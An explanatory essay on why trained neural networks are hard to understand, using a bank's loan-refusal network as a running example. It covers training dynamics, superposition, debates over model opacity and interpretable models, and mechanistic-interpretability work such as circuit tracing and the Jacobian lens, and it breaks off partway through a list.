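Another surprise, called the edge of stability, now has a much better explanation. For a single weight w with the loss ½sw², where s is the sharpness, or how steeply the loss curves, the gradient is sw. Each update therefore multiplies w by 1 − εs, where ε is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a sharpness of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps over the minimum but lands closer to it each time. With a sharpness of 25, the factor is −1.5, and each jump lands further away. The boundary between shrinking and growing jumps is at a sharpness of 2/ε, which is 20 here.

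In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that when networks train on the whole dataset at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/ε, the boundary beyond which one might expect training to fail, and stays there. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes how later work explained this. When the sharpness gets too high, the weights start to oscillate, and in a real network the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down. By 2025, researchers could predict the average path of the weights closely enough to match experiments. They still have no quantitative explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place in realistic networks.

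### What theory can already predict

Simon and colleagues expect such successes to add up to a "mechanics" of learning. They point out that nothing about training is hidden, and that the central challenge is "not opacity, but complexity". This doesn't contradict Stein and Raidl, because Simon and colleagues use "opacity" to mean a lack of access, while Stein and Raidl use it to mean a lack of understanding. Both think that researchers have full access and that complexity is the obstacle, but they disagree about how much of that complexity theory can overcome.

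For the two-weight network, theory can predict the final weights without replaying the training steps. When those steps are very small, certain combinations of weights stay constant throughout training, in this case v² − w². The first network started at w = 0.5 and v = 2, so the difference was 3.75. Training had to end with w times v equal to 2, and the only positive values that satisfy both conditions are about w = 0.93 and v = 2.15. The actual run, which used larger steps, ended at about 0.94 and 2.14. The second network started with equal weights, so they had to stay equal, and each ended at √2, or about 1.41.

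This explains why the two networks ended up with different weights, and it doesn't require calculating any updates. In a large network, however, each such constant involves many weights. The constants limit which combinations of values the weights can take, but they don't fix any one weight at −0.82.

Theorists can also solve the equations that describe how deep linear networks learn. These networks have several layers but no activation functions. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, from suitable starting weights, they learn the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. Ordinary networks often do something similar, learning simple functions before complicated ones. If the bank's network responded to debts long before length of employment, this theory might explain why.

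Choosing a network's initial weights involves less guesswork than Stein and Raidl imply. For very wide networks, theorists can derive how large the weights should be so that signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers. They can also predict a difference between "lazy" training, in which the weights hardly move, and "rich" training, in which the network learns new features. Simon and colleagues demonstrate this by training a network of 200 units to imitate a network of three. When they multiply its output by a small number, its weights grow and gather around the three units' features. When they multiply it by a large number, the weights barely move, although the loss still falls. A researcher who knows the theory can anticipate which kind of training will occur, which is what Stein and Raidl mean by pragmatic understanding.

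For the largest networks, the most useful regularities are scaling laws. Within a family of networks, the final loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the number of weights. If the exponent for computation were −0.1, doubling the computation would always cut the loss by about 7%. Researchers use these laws to plan large training runs. They can't yet derive the exponents from the data and the design of the network, so the laws predict the outcome of training without explaining it.

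Roberts, Yaida and Hanin take the comparison with physics furthest in their book on deep learning theory. *Deep neural networks are not opaque*, an online summary of the book, likens a list of a network's weights to a list of the positions and speeds of the atoms in a gas. Nobody needs the list of atoms to know that heating a sealed container raises the pressure. The three look for quantities like temperature and pressure in networks, and they study together all the networks that random initialisation could produce, instead of one at a time. Their theory predicts that training becomes chaotic when a network has about as many layers as units per layer, or more.

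A reader of the summary objected that the theory would not help answer questions about a particular model. For example, if a language model says that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, the theory does not show whether the model stores the wrong answer or stores the right one and fails to give it. Simon and colleagues would probably agree, since they call tracking individual weights in practical systems "all but hopeless".

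### Is some of the opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity in machine learning may be irreducible. They argue that training needs feedback and sensitivity to data, so removing these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. They add that trying to reduce opacity by any means other than building interpretable models from the start "might be a pipe dream".

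The linear models in Summers and Dinneen's experiment are a problem for this argument. Each update to a linear model also depends on the data and all of the model's current weights, yet a tiny change at the start made no difference to its predictions. So feedback and dependence on data are not enough to make training hard to anticipate. The instability appeared with the middle layer, and Kwok and colleagues could reduce it while the networks still learned. Nobody has eliminated it in deep networks or shown that it has to stay at its present level.

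A process can be sensitive to small changes and still be well understood, as the logistic map shows. When r is 4, x can be written as the square of the sine of an angle, and each step doubles the angle. Ten steps multiply a small difference between two angles by 1,024, which explains why 0.51 and 0.52 end up so far apart. It also follows that, from almost any starting point, about a fifth of the values fall below 0.1 in the long run. A person who knows this understands the map very well, even though a small error in the starting value would ruin any forecast of the thousandth step.

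Nothing so simple is known for the training of a realistic network, but the results so far follow a similar pattern. Theory does best with averages and overall behaviour, such as the final loss or the sharpness. Stein and Raidl allow for this when they suggest that scientists look for the right level of "coarse-graining", or describing a system by a few summary quantities instead of all its parts. They note that biologists can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall without following each animal. The claim of irreducibility is most plausible for a single weight, which nobody knows how to predict without running the training. But a shortcut may still exist, and Stein and Raidl do not prove otherwise.

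They also claim that learning opacity is not due to cognitive limitation. This is hard to reconcile with their own account of pragmatic understanding, because what someone can anticipate without an exact calculation depends on the person. That dependence fits Boge and Grünke's view that the opacity of training is contingent.

The most useful explanation for the nurse may be statistical. The engineer could retrain the network 1,000 times with different random choices and find that, say, 400 of the networks refuse her. That would show that her case is borderline and the refusal depended heavily on chance. A better theory might one day predict the 40% from the data.

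## Why can an output not simply be traced back through the network?

Suppose the engineer looks at one finished network that refuses the nurse. She might expect to trace the score back through the layers to the figures in the nurse's record that lowered it.

### Ten million pathways

Suppose the network has ten inputs, one output, and three hidden layers (the layers in between) of 100 units each. Every unit sends its result to every unit in the next layer, so the number of weights is

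10 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100 × 1 = 21,100

An information pathway runs from one input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. With ten inputs to start from and 100 units to choose from in each layer, the number of pathways is

10 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 10,000,000

Checking all 10 million pathways at one per second would take an engineer 116 days of nonstop work. A fourth hidden layer of 100 units would add only 10,000 weights but multiply the number of pathways by 100, to a billion.

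Calculating the score takes far less work, because each unit adds up everything it receives before passing on a single number. The whole calculation needs about 21,100 multiplications, which a person spending ten seconds on each could finish in about 59 hours. That person would have the right score but would not know what produced it, because once a unit has added up 100 numbers, the sum does not show which of them made it large.

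Yet a huge number of pathways need not make a network hard to explain. If the units had no activation function and just passed on their sums, each pathway would contribute its input multiplied by the four weights along the way. The engineer could multiply the weights along each of the million pathways that start at the applicant's debts, then add the results to get one number, the total effect of debts on the score. Ten such numbers and a constant would replace the entire network, and they would be the same for every applicant. A computer could find them almost instantly.

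### Pathways that change with the input

Activation functions rule out this shortcut. A unit with a negative sum outputs zero, which blocks every pathway through it. In the network with three hidden layers, each unit lies on 100,000 pathways. A unit's sum depends on the applicant, so different applicants may have different pathways open.

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the effect. Its first unit is the one from the start of the report, with a weight of 2 on income and −1.5 on debts. Its second unit responds only when debts exceed income:

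score = 0.5 + 0.5 × max(0, 2 × income − 1.5 × debts) − 0.4 × max(0, debts − income)

Three applicants each have an income of 0.5 but different debts. The effective weights in the table are the total effects of income and debts along the open pathways.

| Debts | Units that pass on a signal | Effective weight on income | Effective weight on debts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | First | 1.0 | −0.75 | 0.70 |
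| 0.6 | Both | 1.4 | −1.15 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | Second | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.34 |

Even in this network, with only four pathways, how much debts matter depends on the applicant. Paying off 0.1 of debt would raise the middle applicant's score by 0.115 and the last applicant's by 0.04.

The engineer can calculate effective weights for the nurse in the same way. Ten weights and a constant would reproduce her score exactly, but they would apply only to applicants who activate the same units. They would not explain why those units were active, which also depends on her record. The 300 hidden units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations. Most of these can never occur with ten inputs, just as no applicant with any income or debts can switch off both units in the small network, but those that can occur may still be far too many to list.

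Transformers, the design behind most language models, have pathways that depend on the input even more. In a transformer, each token gathers information from itself and from earlier tokens through a step known as attention. The model calculates a relevance score s for each of these tokens and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

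It then mixes the information from the tokens in these proportions. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. Changing a word in the text might turn the scores into 0, 1 and 2, which would reverse the shares without altering any trained weight.

A unit with a threshold can only open or close a pathway, whereas attention can also give the pathway any strength in between. A large model performs many attention calculations in parallel in each layer. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each one produces about 500,000 attention shares. These shares depend on the text as well as the stored weights, so the model has to calculate them again for each new text, and nobody can read them from the weights alone.

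### One unit, several features

Even if the engineer knew which pathways were open for the nurse, she would still need to know what information they carried. She could try to name what each unit responds to, such as "debts exceed income" in the small network. This works for some units in real networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of curve-detecting units in an image classifier, but reports that such clear cases seem rare in large language models, where many units respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these units polysemantic.

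The proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has units by giving each feature a pattern across several units. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training tiny networks to compress five features into two units and then recover them. When the features were often present together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

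If the first feature in the pentagon points along the first unit, then by trigonometry the five features, each present alone at full strength, give that unit values of 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. (Units in this layer can have negative values.) An engineer who saw a value of 0.31 could not tell whether it came from the second feature, the fifth, or a weak instance of the first.

The network can usually identify which features are present by using both units together. When only the first feature is present, its reading is 1, and a threshold can remove the weaker readings for the others. But when the first and third features are both present, each gets a reading of 0.19, while the absent second feature gets 0.62. This error does little harm overall if the first and third features rarely occur together.

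With many units, a network has room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost perpendicular, and so interfere only slightly, can grow exponentially with the number of units. However, Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. A later theoretical work, *From Approximation to Emergence*, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites work that found some meaningful features with a more complicated shape than a single direction.

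If the bank's network contains superposition, the engineer can learn little from a strong pathway from postcode to score, because the units along it might also carry information about late payments. She could not separate the two by looking at one unit at a time. Researchers have since built tools meant to separate such features and trace the connections between them. They have also trained networks with most weights set to zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace.

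### Is size to blame?

Søgaard asks which property of deep networks would be enough by itself to make a model opaque. To test a property, he adds it to a model that people consider transparent and sees whether the model becomes opaque. His starting models include a small decision tree, which reaches a prediction through a series of questions, and a small naive Bayes classifier. Such a classifier might count how often each word occurs in positive and negative film reviews and combine the results as if the words were independent.

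He adds properties to simple models instead of removing them from networks because a network may be opaque for several reasons at once. If a book is hard to read because of both its subject and its long sentences, shortening the sentences will not make it easy to read.

| Property | Meaning | Enough for inference opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | The model has a great many parameters | Yes | No |
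| Continuity | Values vary smoothly instead of being yes or no | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | The effect of an input can change, as at a threshold | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal values have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of data in some order | No | Yes, unless the order provably makes no difference |

To illustrate the effect of size, Søgaard imagines a naive Bayes classifier with millions of parameters. People can understand its verdict on a short review when told that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, but a long review contains too many relevant words to keep in mind. The large classifier is therefore inference-opaque, although anyone can still work out where a single parameter came from by counting words in the training data.

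Søgaard rejects the other candidates because simple models can have the same properties and still be easy to follow. Small decision trees and tax systems with thresholds are nonlinear, and Naive Bayes uses continuous probabilities. As for instrumentality, scientists often calculate one quantity from several measurements, such as mass from volume and density, without confusing anyone.

Søgaard's argument about incrementality is more abstract: a random number generator could, by an extraordinary coincidence, produce exactly the same network as a long training run. The two networks would be equally hard to follow, so the way a network was produced cannot be what makes it inference-opaque. Søgaard also says he has found no small inference-opaque model in the literature, and he offers the bold hypothesis that none exists.

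The network that represents five features in two units fits this hypothesis. Each unit is ambiguous, but the network is so small that Elhage and colleagues could work out how it operates. The network without activation functions fits less well. It has 21,100 weights and ten million pathways, yet ten numbers and a constant describe it completely. Søgaard could reply that size should mean the size of the smallest model that does the same job. But then nonlinearity matters, because it prevents the bank's network from being reduced to ten numbers and a constant. It seems that neither a large number of weights nor nonlinearity is enough for inference opacity, but the combination often is.

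Søgaard considers whether the properties might cause opacity together. He replies that many deep networks lack at least one of them, and that some methods usually considered transparent, such as certain collections of decision trees, are large, instrumental and incremental. This is a good answer to the claim that neural networks are opaque in a unique way, but it does not address the combination of size and nonlinearity.

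The philosopher John Zerilli suggested in 2022 that a large linear model remains intelligible because people can inspect it piece by piece, even if they cannot take it in all at once. Søgaard objects that using linearity as the test would make some trivial rules unintelligible. For example, a rule that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2 is nonlinear but easy to understand.

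The objection shows that linearity is the wrong criterion, but Zerilli is right that the models differ. In a linear model with a million inputs, a single number gives the direct effect of one input in every case. In the bank's network, the effect of debts may depend on the rest of the applicant's record. This is close to what Beisbart means by a missing higher-level description, since the effect of debts can be stated briefly for the linear model but not for the network.

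### Complex for whom?

Søgaard partly agrees with what Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, call the "received view" in research on explainable AI. On this view, opacity is an intrinsic property of a model that results from its complexity and its use of numbers instead of readable symbols. Researchers who hold this view usually count linear models, decision trees and rule lists as transparent and neural networks as black boxes. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), for example, treats a model as more transparent if a person can think it through as a whole, and gives complexity "a dominant place" in deciding whether this is possible. Søgaard agrees that complexity contributes to opacity, but denies that a model is transparent just because it is a decision tree, or opaque just because it lacks symbols.

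Facchini and Termine object that the same model can be transparent for one purpose and opaque for another. They give two examples:

- Neuroscientists who study vision regard deep networks as more transparent than rule-based models, because the networks show how something built roughly like a brain could carry out visual tasks.
- A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, because neither reveals the mechanism.

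They suspect that the received view is popular because most people in the field are computer scientists, whose usual job is to check how a system works inside. Simple symbolic models make that job easier.

These examples are compatible with the claim that size makes it hard to follow how a model reaches its output. The biologist can follow every step of a small decision tree, but she calls it opaque because it does not explain the disease itself. Facchini and Termine classify her complaint as link opacity. They discuss complexity separately, under access opacity, where they accept that a model becomes harder to explain, predict and control as it grows more complex. They therefore limit the received view more than they overturn it.

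They define access to an element of a system as knowing where it is and what role it plays in the whole. By this definition, the engineer lacks access to most units in the bank's network, even though she can print their outputs. How much access someone needs depends on the person. A biologist who uses a model to predict cancer may need only a general description of its functions, while someone who checks its reliability may also need to know about the algorithm, the code and the hardware.

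Facchini and Termine also challenge Søgaard on instrumentality. They describe semantic opacity, in which people cannot give a suitable meaning to the information in a model or to the steps by which the model uses it. Each condition in a rule-based system can refer to something in the world, but a weight in a network is just a value that helps keep the prediction error low. Søgaard is right that people can handle a combined quantity such as mass, but mass has a name and is useful outside the model. A unit that responds at 0.31 to one feature and −0.81 to another may have neither advantage. People may still be able to work out the meaning in a small network, so semantic opacity is probably hardest to overcome in large ones.

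### Are simpler models the answer?

The bank could replace its network with a simpler model, but choosing a type of model with a reputation for transparency would not guarantee that a person could follow it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) considers a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Linear models with thousands of inputs, very long lists of rules and very deep decision trees all fail this test. Lipton concludes that such models may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

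Decision trees also show that someone can follow one prediction without understanding the whole model. A tree with 20 yes-or-no questions on each path can have more than a million paths. The bank could explain any refusal by listing the 20 answers that led to it, but nobody could understand the entire tree.

The parts of a simple model can mislead too. Lipton notes that a linear model may link flu vaccination to either a higher or a lower risk of flu, depending on whether its inputs include old age or a weak immune system. A reader who can see the weight on vaccination can therefore still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

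Nobody has established how small a model must be for a person to work through it. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit for an ordinary person at two variables in a linear model or four endings in a decision tree. That would exclude the bank's model, which has ten inputs, although an applicant could easily do ten multiplications with a pencil. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared the performance of interpretable models and limited the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable.

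Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, makes the best-known case for designing interpretable models from the start. She uses "interpretable" to describe a model with a restricted form that makes it useful to people in a particular field. For example, it might have few terms, or a score that can only rise with income. The model's calculation is itself the explanation, so the explanation is accurate.

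Rudin argues that making a model interpretable does not always make it less accurate. She says complex and simple methods often perform about equally well when the data are tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team improved performance much more by interpreting the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

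Her most striking example is an alternative to COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, which uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS found a model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is a man aged 18 to 20,
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. It also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff have a 1% chance of entering each of 130 answers incorrectly, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

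CORELS finds short lists of rules by minimising

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, a new rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. Finding the best list is computationally hard, and Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models often take more work and expertise to build. She thinks the effort is worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences, and she suggests banning black boxes from some high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well.

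The comparison with COMPAS shows that three rules can match a long questionnaire, but it is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may appear, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) directly compared a black box with an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input. The black box had a 0.917 chance of ranking a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and the interpretable model had a 0.900 chance. A bank might accept that difference. Rudin's case is harder to apply to images and text, where the inputs are pixels and tokens instead of meaningful features. She expects that some interpretability is possible for images without a loss of accuracy, but says it is much harder to define.

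### Do people use simple models better?

A model may be simple enough to follow and still not help people make better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. The model was either clear, with its weights shown, or a black box. For typical apartments, all participants saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

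The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced the apartment far too high. A participant who could see that weight had the information needed to spot the mistake.

| Participants | Design | Did people follow the clear two-input model more closely than the eight-input black box? | How well did people with a clear model correct the price of the odd apartment? |
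|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | New York prices | No | Worse than with a black box |
| 750 | Prices divided by ten | No | Worse |
| 1,000 | Participants made their own estimates first | No | No difference |
| 800 | Half saw a warning about odd apartments | Not tested | Worse without the warning, no difference with it |

In the first two experiments, people who saw the clear model with two inputs were the best at guessing its predictions. In the first, they also reported slightly more confidence in the model, but they did not follow it more closely than others followed the black box with eight inputs. On typical apartments, they would have done better to accept the model's price than to adjust it.

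Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible weights distracted people from the apartment itself. The last experiment supports this, since pointing out the odd combination of rooms removed the disadvantage. The clear model with eight inputs, which displayed the most information, led to the worst results on typical apartments, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. The participants were members of the public recruited online and used only linear models. An experienced loan officer might make better use of the weights. But the experiments show that people who can simulate a model may still miss its mistakes.

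Newer studies suggest that the best way to simplify a model depends on the task. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, trained small neural networks to classify wines and mushrooms by six attributes. They gave 340 people a simplified account of a network, as weights, a decision tree or both, and asked them to predict its answers. Weights helped most with wine, where the attributes had roughly linear effects, and the tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were not linear. People found the tree harder to use from memory. They also found it harder to say what change would reverse an answer than to predict the answer, which is a problem for applicants who want to know how to get a loan.

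Another approach keeps the network but makes it pass through concepts that people recognise. A concept bottleneck model first estimates named properties of the input and then uses them to reach its answer. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and laypeople could change the estimated properties and see the effect. They did so less over time, which the study takes as a sign that they had come to understand the model. But the experts said they gave its predictions little weight and preferred their own intuition.

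People can also predict some very complex models without any simplified account. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. The researchers expected them to succeed only if the algorithm followed a single concept that came easily to mind and that people judged the same way as the algorithm.

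Participants were right 85% of the time for algorithms that met these conditions and 54% of the time for the others. Guessing would give 50%. The predictable algorithms included one that used a language model to rate the quality of writing. Participants did poorly with an algorithm that ranked posts by the proportion of commas in their punctuation, even though it is simple enough for a child to carry out.

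Part of this result follows from the design. People who judge a concept as the algorithm does will predict it well once they identify it, and the researchers made some algorithms less predictable by adding random noise. Still, the comma rule shows that a simple calculation can be hard to guess from examples, and the ratings of writing show that a complex one can be easy to predict. Participants did not trace how the algorithm reached its result in either case. The nurse might learn from other people's experience that the bank tends to refuse applicants with high debts, but this would not explain why it refused her when her debts are unremarkable.

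## How far have researchers traced the pathways of trained networks?

The engineer could still try to explain from inside the network why the nurse was refused if she had a better tool than a printout of every unit. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability build such tools. They try to work out the steps by which a trained network produces its output, and they call the part that carries out a particular task a circuit. Most of their recent work is on language models, which are a hard test of whether anyone can trace a network's pathways because they have far more of them than the bank's network.

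### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe a method they developed at the AI company Anthropic. They first replace the model's units with something easier to read, because superposition leaves many units responding to several unrelated things. A transformer alternates attention with layers of ordinary units. The team kept the attention and trained a substitute for the ordinary units, called a cross-layer transcoder. It consists of learned features, which are artificial units that each read the model's state at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. Training the transcoder minimises

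error in reproducing the units' output + λ × penalty for active features

The penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token, which tends to make each feature easier to name. The largest set for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, had 30 million features, and an average token activated about 235 of them. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

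Researchers often call such a set of features a dictionary. An older kind, the sparse autoencoder, describes what a layer contains at one point in the calculation. A transcoder replaces part of the calculation, so researchers can measure how much one feature directly affects another.

To measure these effects on a particular prompt, the team fixes the attention shares at the values they had in the original model. It also adds a correction, called an error node, wherever the features fail to reproduce the original numbers. The substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

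effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. It contributes 1.5 to that feature's input, which is the sum of all such contributions. Like the nurse's effective weights, the traced graph describes only one input, in this case a single prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The next step is therefore to find the nodes that matter most, counting their indirect effects as well as their direct ones. Let A be a table of the share of each node's input that comes from each other node, ignoring plus and minus signs. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along all two-step paths, and multiplying again gives the three-step paths. The total is

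A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, the table that leaves any other unchanged when multiplied by it. A computer can calculate the right-hand side without listing a single path.

An algorithm then removes the nodes with little influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of pruning one prompt's graph to different sizes. The completeness score in the table measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from remaining parts of the graph that people can interpret.

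| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 0.58 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 236 | 0.87 |

A few dozen nodes account for more than half of the network's behavior, but each further gain takes more nodes. The last 99 nodes raise the score by only 0.04.

The pruned graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the substitute might reach the same output through different calculations. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening chosen features in the original and checking whether the rest of the calculation changes as the graph predicts.

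### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or memorised a similar sentence.

The researchers sorted the graph's features by hand into groups with related meanings. The "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group, and the word "capital" activated a group that promoted the names of capitals. Both routes led to a group that promoted "Austin". The graph also contained a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut that operated alongside the two-step route.

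They then intervened in the original model:

- Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model answered with the capitals of other states.
- Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals.
- Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, changed the answer to "Sacramento".

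The last test is the most convincing. If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California in the middle of the calculation should not have made it answer Sacramento.

A graph can show a model's general method correctly but get some details wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku added 36 and 59 using one route for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should likewise have made it add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

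These interventions are also fairly imprecise. The team usually changed several features at once, tried different ranges of layers and reported the range with the largest effect. They held the attention shares fixed, so the tests could not detect effects caused by changes in attention.

### How much do the graphs cover?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that this is hard to quantify, and that even when the graphs succeed, they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released tools for others to trace openly available models and described the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps.

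Some of the gap comes from errors in the substitute model. The learned features reproduced the units' output with an error of 21.7% in Haiku and 11.5% in a smaller research model with 18 layers. Without prompt-specific corrections, the substitute for the smaller model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. Ameisen and colleagues excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with over 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would presumably be higher.

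The graphs predict the effects of some interventions well. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But predictions get worse across more layers. One layer after an intervention, the changes in the substitute and the original pointed in similar directions, with a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew considerably over many layers.

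A more basic gap is that the method holds the attention shares fixed, so it doesn't explain them. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model is likely to continue with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not that the model found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. The same happened with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that responds to text following "(b)", but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that respond to the correct option. According to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Kamath and colleagues have since made progress on explaining attention, but the results are usually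 not simple because the relevant information is spread over several attention calculations.

Error nodes can also hide everything researchers are looking for. Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling, for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal.

Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts where "during" was the right next word. Researchers therefore have to group features by hand, and a mechanism that works the same way on two prompts may look different in the two prompts' graphs.

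When a graph lacks an expected feature, it's hard to know why. Lindsey and colleagues found that in about half the poems they examined, the language model Haiku activated features for a rhyming word before it began the line that ended with that word. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have had no feature for the planned word.

So far, the method has produced partial traces of selected behaviours. The main study of Haiku covers nine groups of cases, and each graph explains the choice of a single token. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when the method works, an experienced reader can usually grasp the overall picture of a graph within one or two hours. At that rate, reading the graphs for a 200-token answer would take 200 to 400 hours, although many of them would overlap. Nobody has measured what share of the model such traces cover.

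Lindsey and colleagues call the model's complexity their most consistent finding, and suspect that only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe its mechanisms faithfully. This partly confirms the worry about pathways, because researchers can find a few important routes among millions, but a description short enough to read omits much of what the model does.

### Reading the steps in between

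Researchers can use a newer method, the Jacobian lens, to look for intermediate results that people can read directly, without tracing complete routes. Gurnee and colleagues introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers that every layer uses and adds to. The lens estimates which words the current numbers make the model likely to produce, immediately or later in the text.

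For each layer, the researchers calculate

J = average of ∂(final state) / ∂(state at this layer)

The fraction is a table of rates, like the gradients used in training. It gives how much the final state would change after a small change at the chosen layer. The researchers average it over many positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects what a pattern of numbers generally leads to rather than just its role in one sentence. Multiplying the current state by J and applying the model's usual final step produces a ranked list of words.

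For example, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. While the model counted, the words "halfway" and "done" ranked highly, although neither appeared in the prompt or the answer. In other cases, the lens revealed a bug in code or the function of a protein before the model mentioned it.

The researchers use the name "J-space" for the set of states that can be built from a few such word patterns. They compare it to the "global workspace", which some neuroscientists think makes information available to many processes in the brain at once, but they take no position on whether the model has any experience. One pattern can serve several purposes. In an example from Anthropic's summary, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent.

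The J-space is a small part of the model. When the researchers blocked it, Claude had trouble with complex reasoning but still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts. Most of the learned features lie outside it. The lens gives mostly noise in about the first third of the layers, and it works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, although the researchers have tried extending it to longer phrases. The lens may therefore show what the model has computed at some point, but it doesn't show every step that led there.

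### Networks with fewer connections

Another option is to train a network with fewer pathways from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After each update, the program kept the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.

They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, deleting the other parts of the model by fixing each at its average value. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary, or dense, model that predicted its training text equally well. Deleting only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

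One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the right mark. In Python, text that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with a single one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. An early unit responds to any opening quotation mark.
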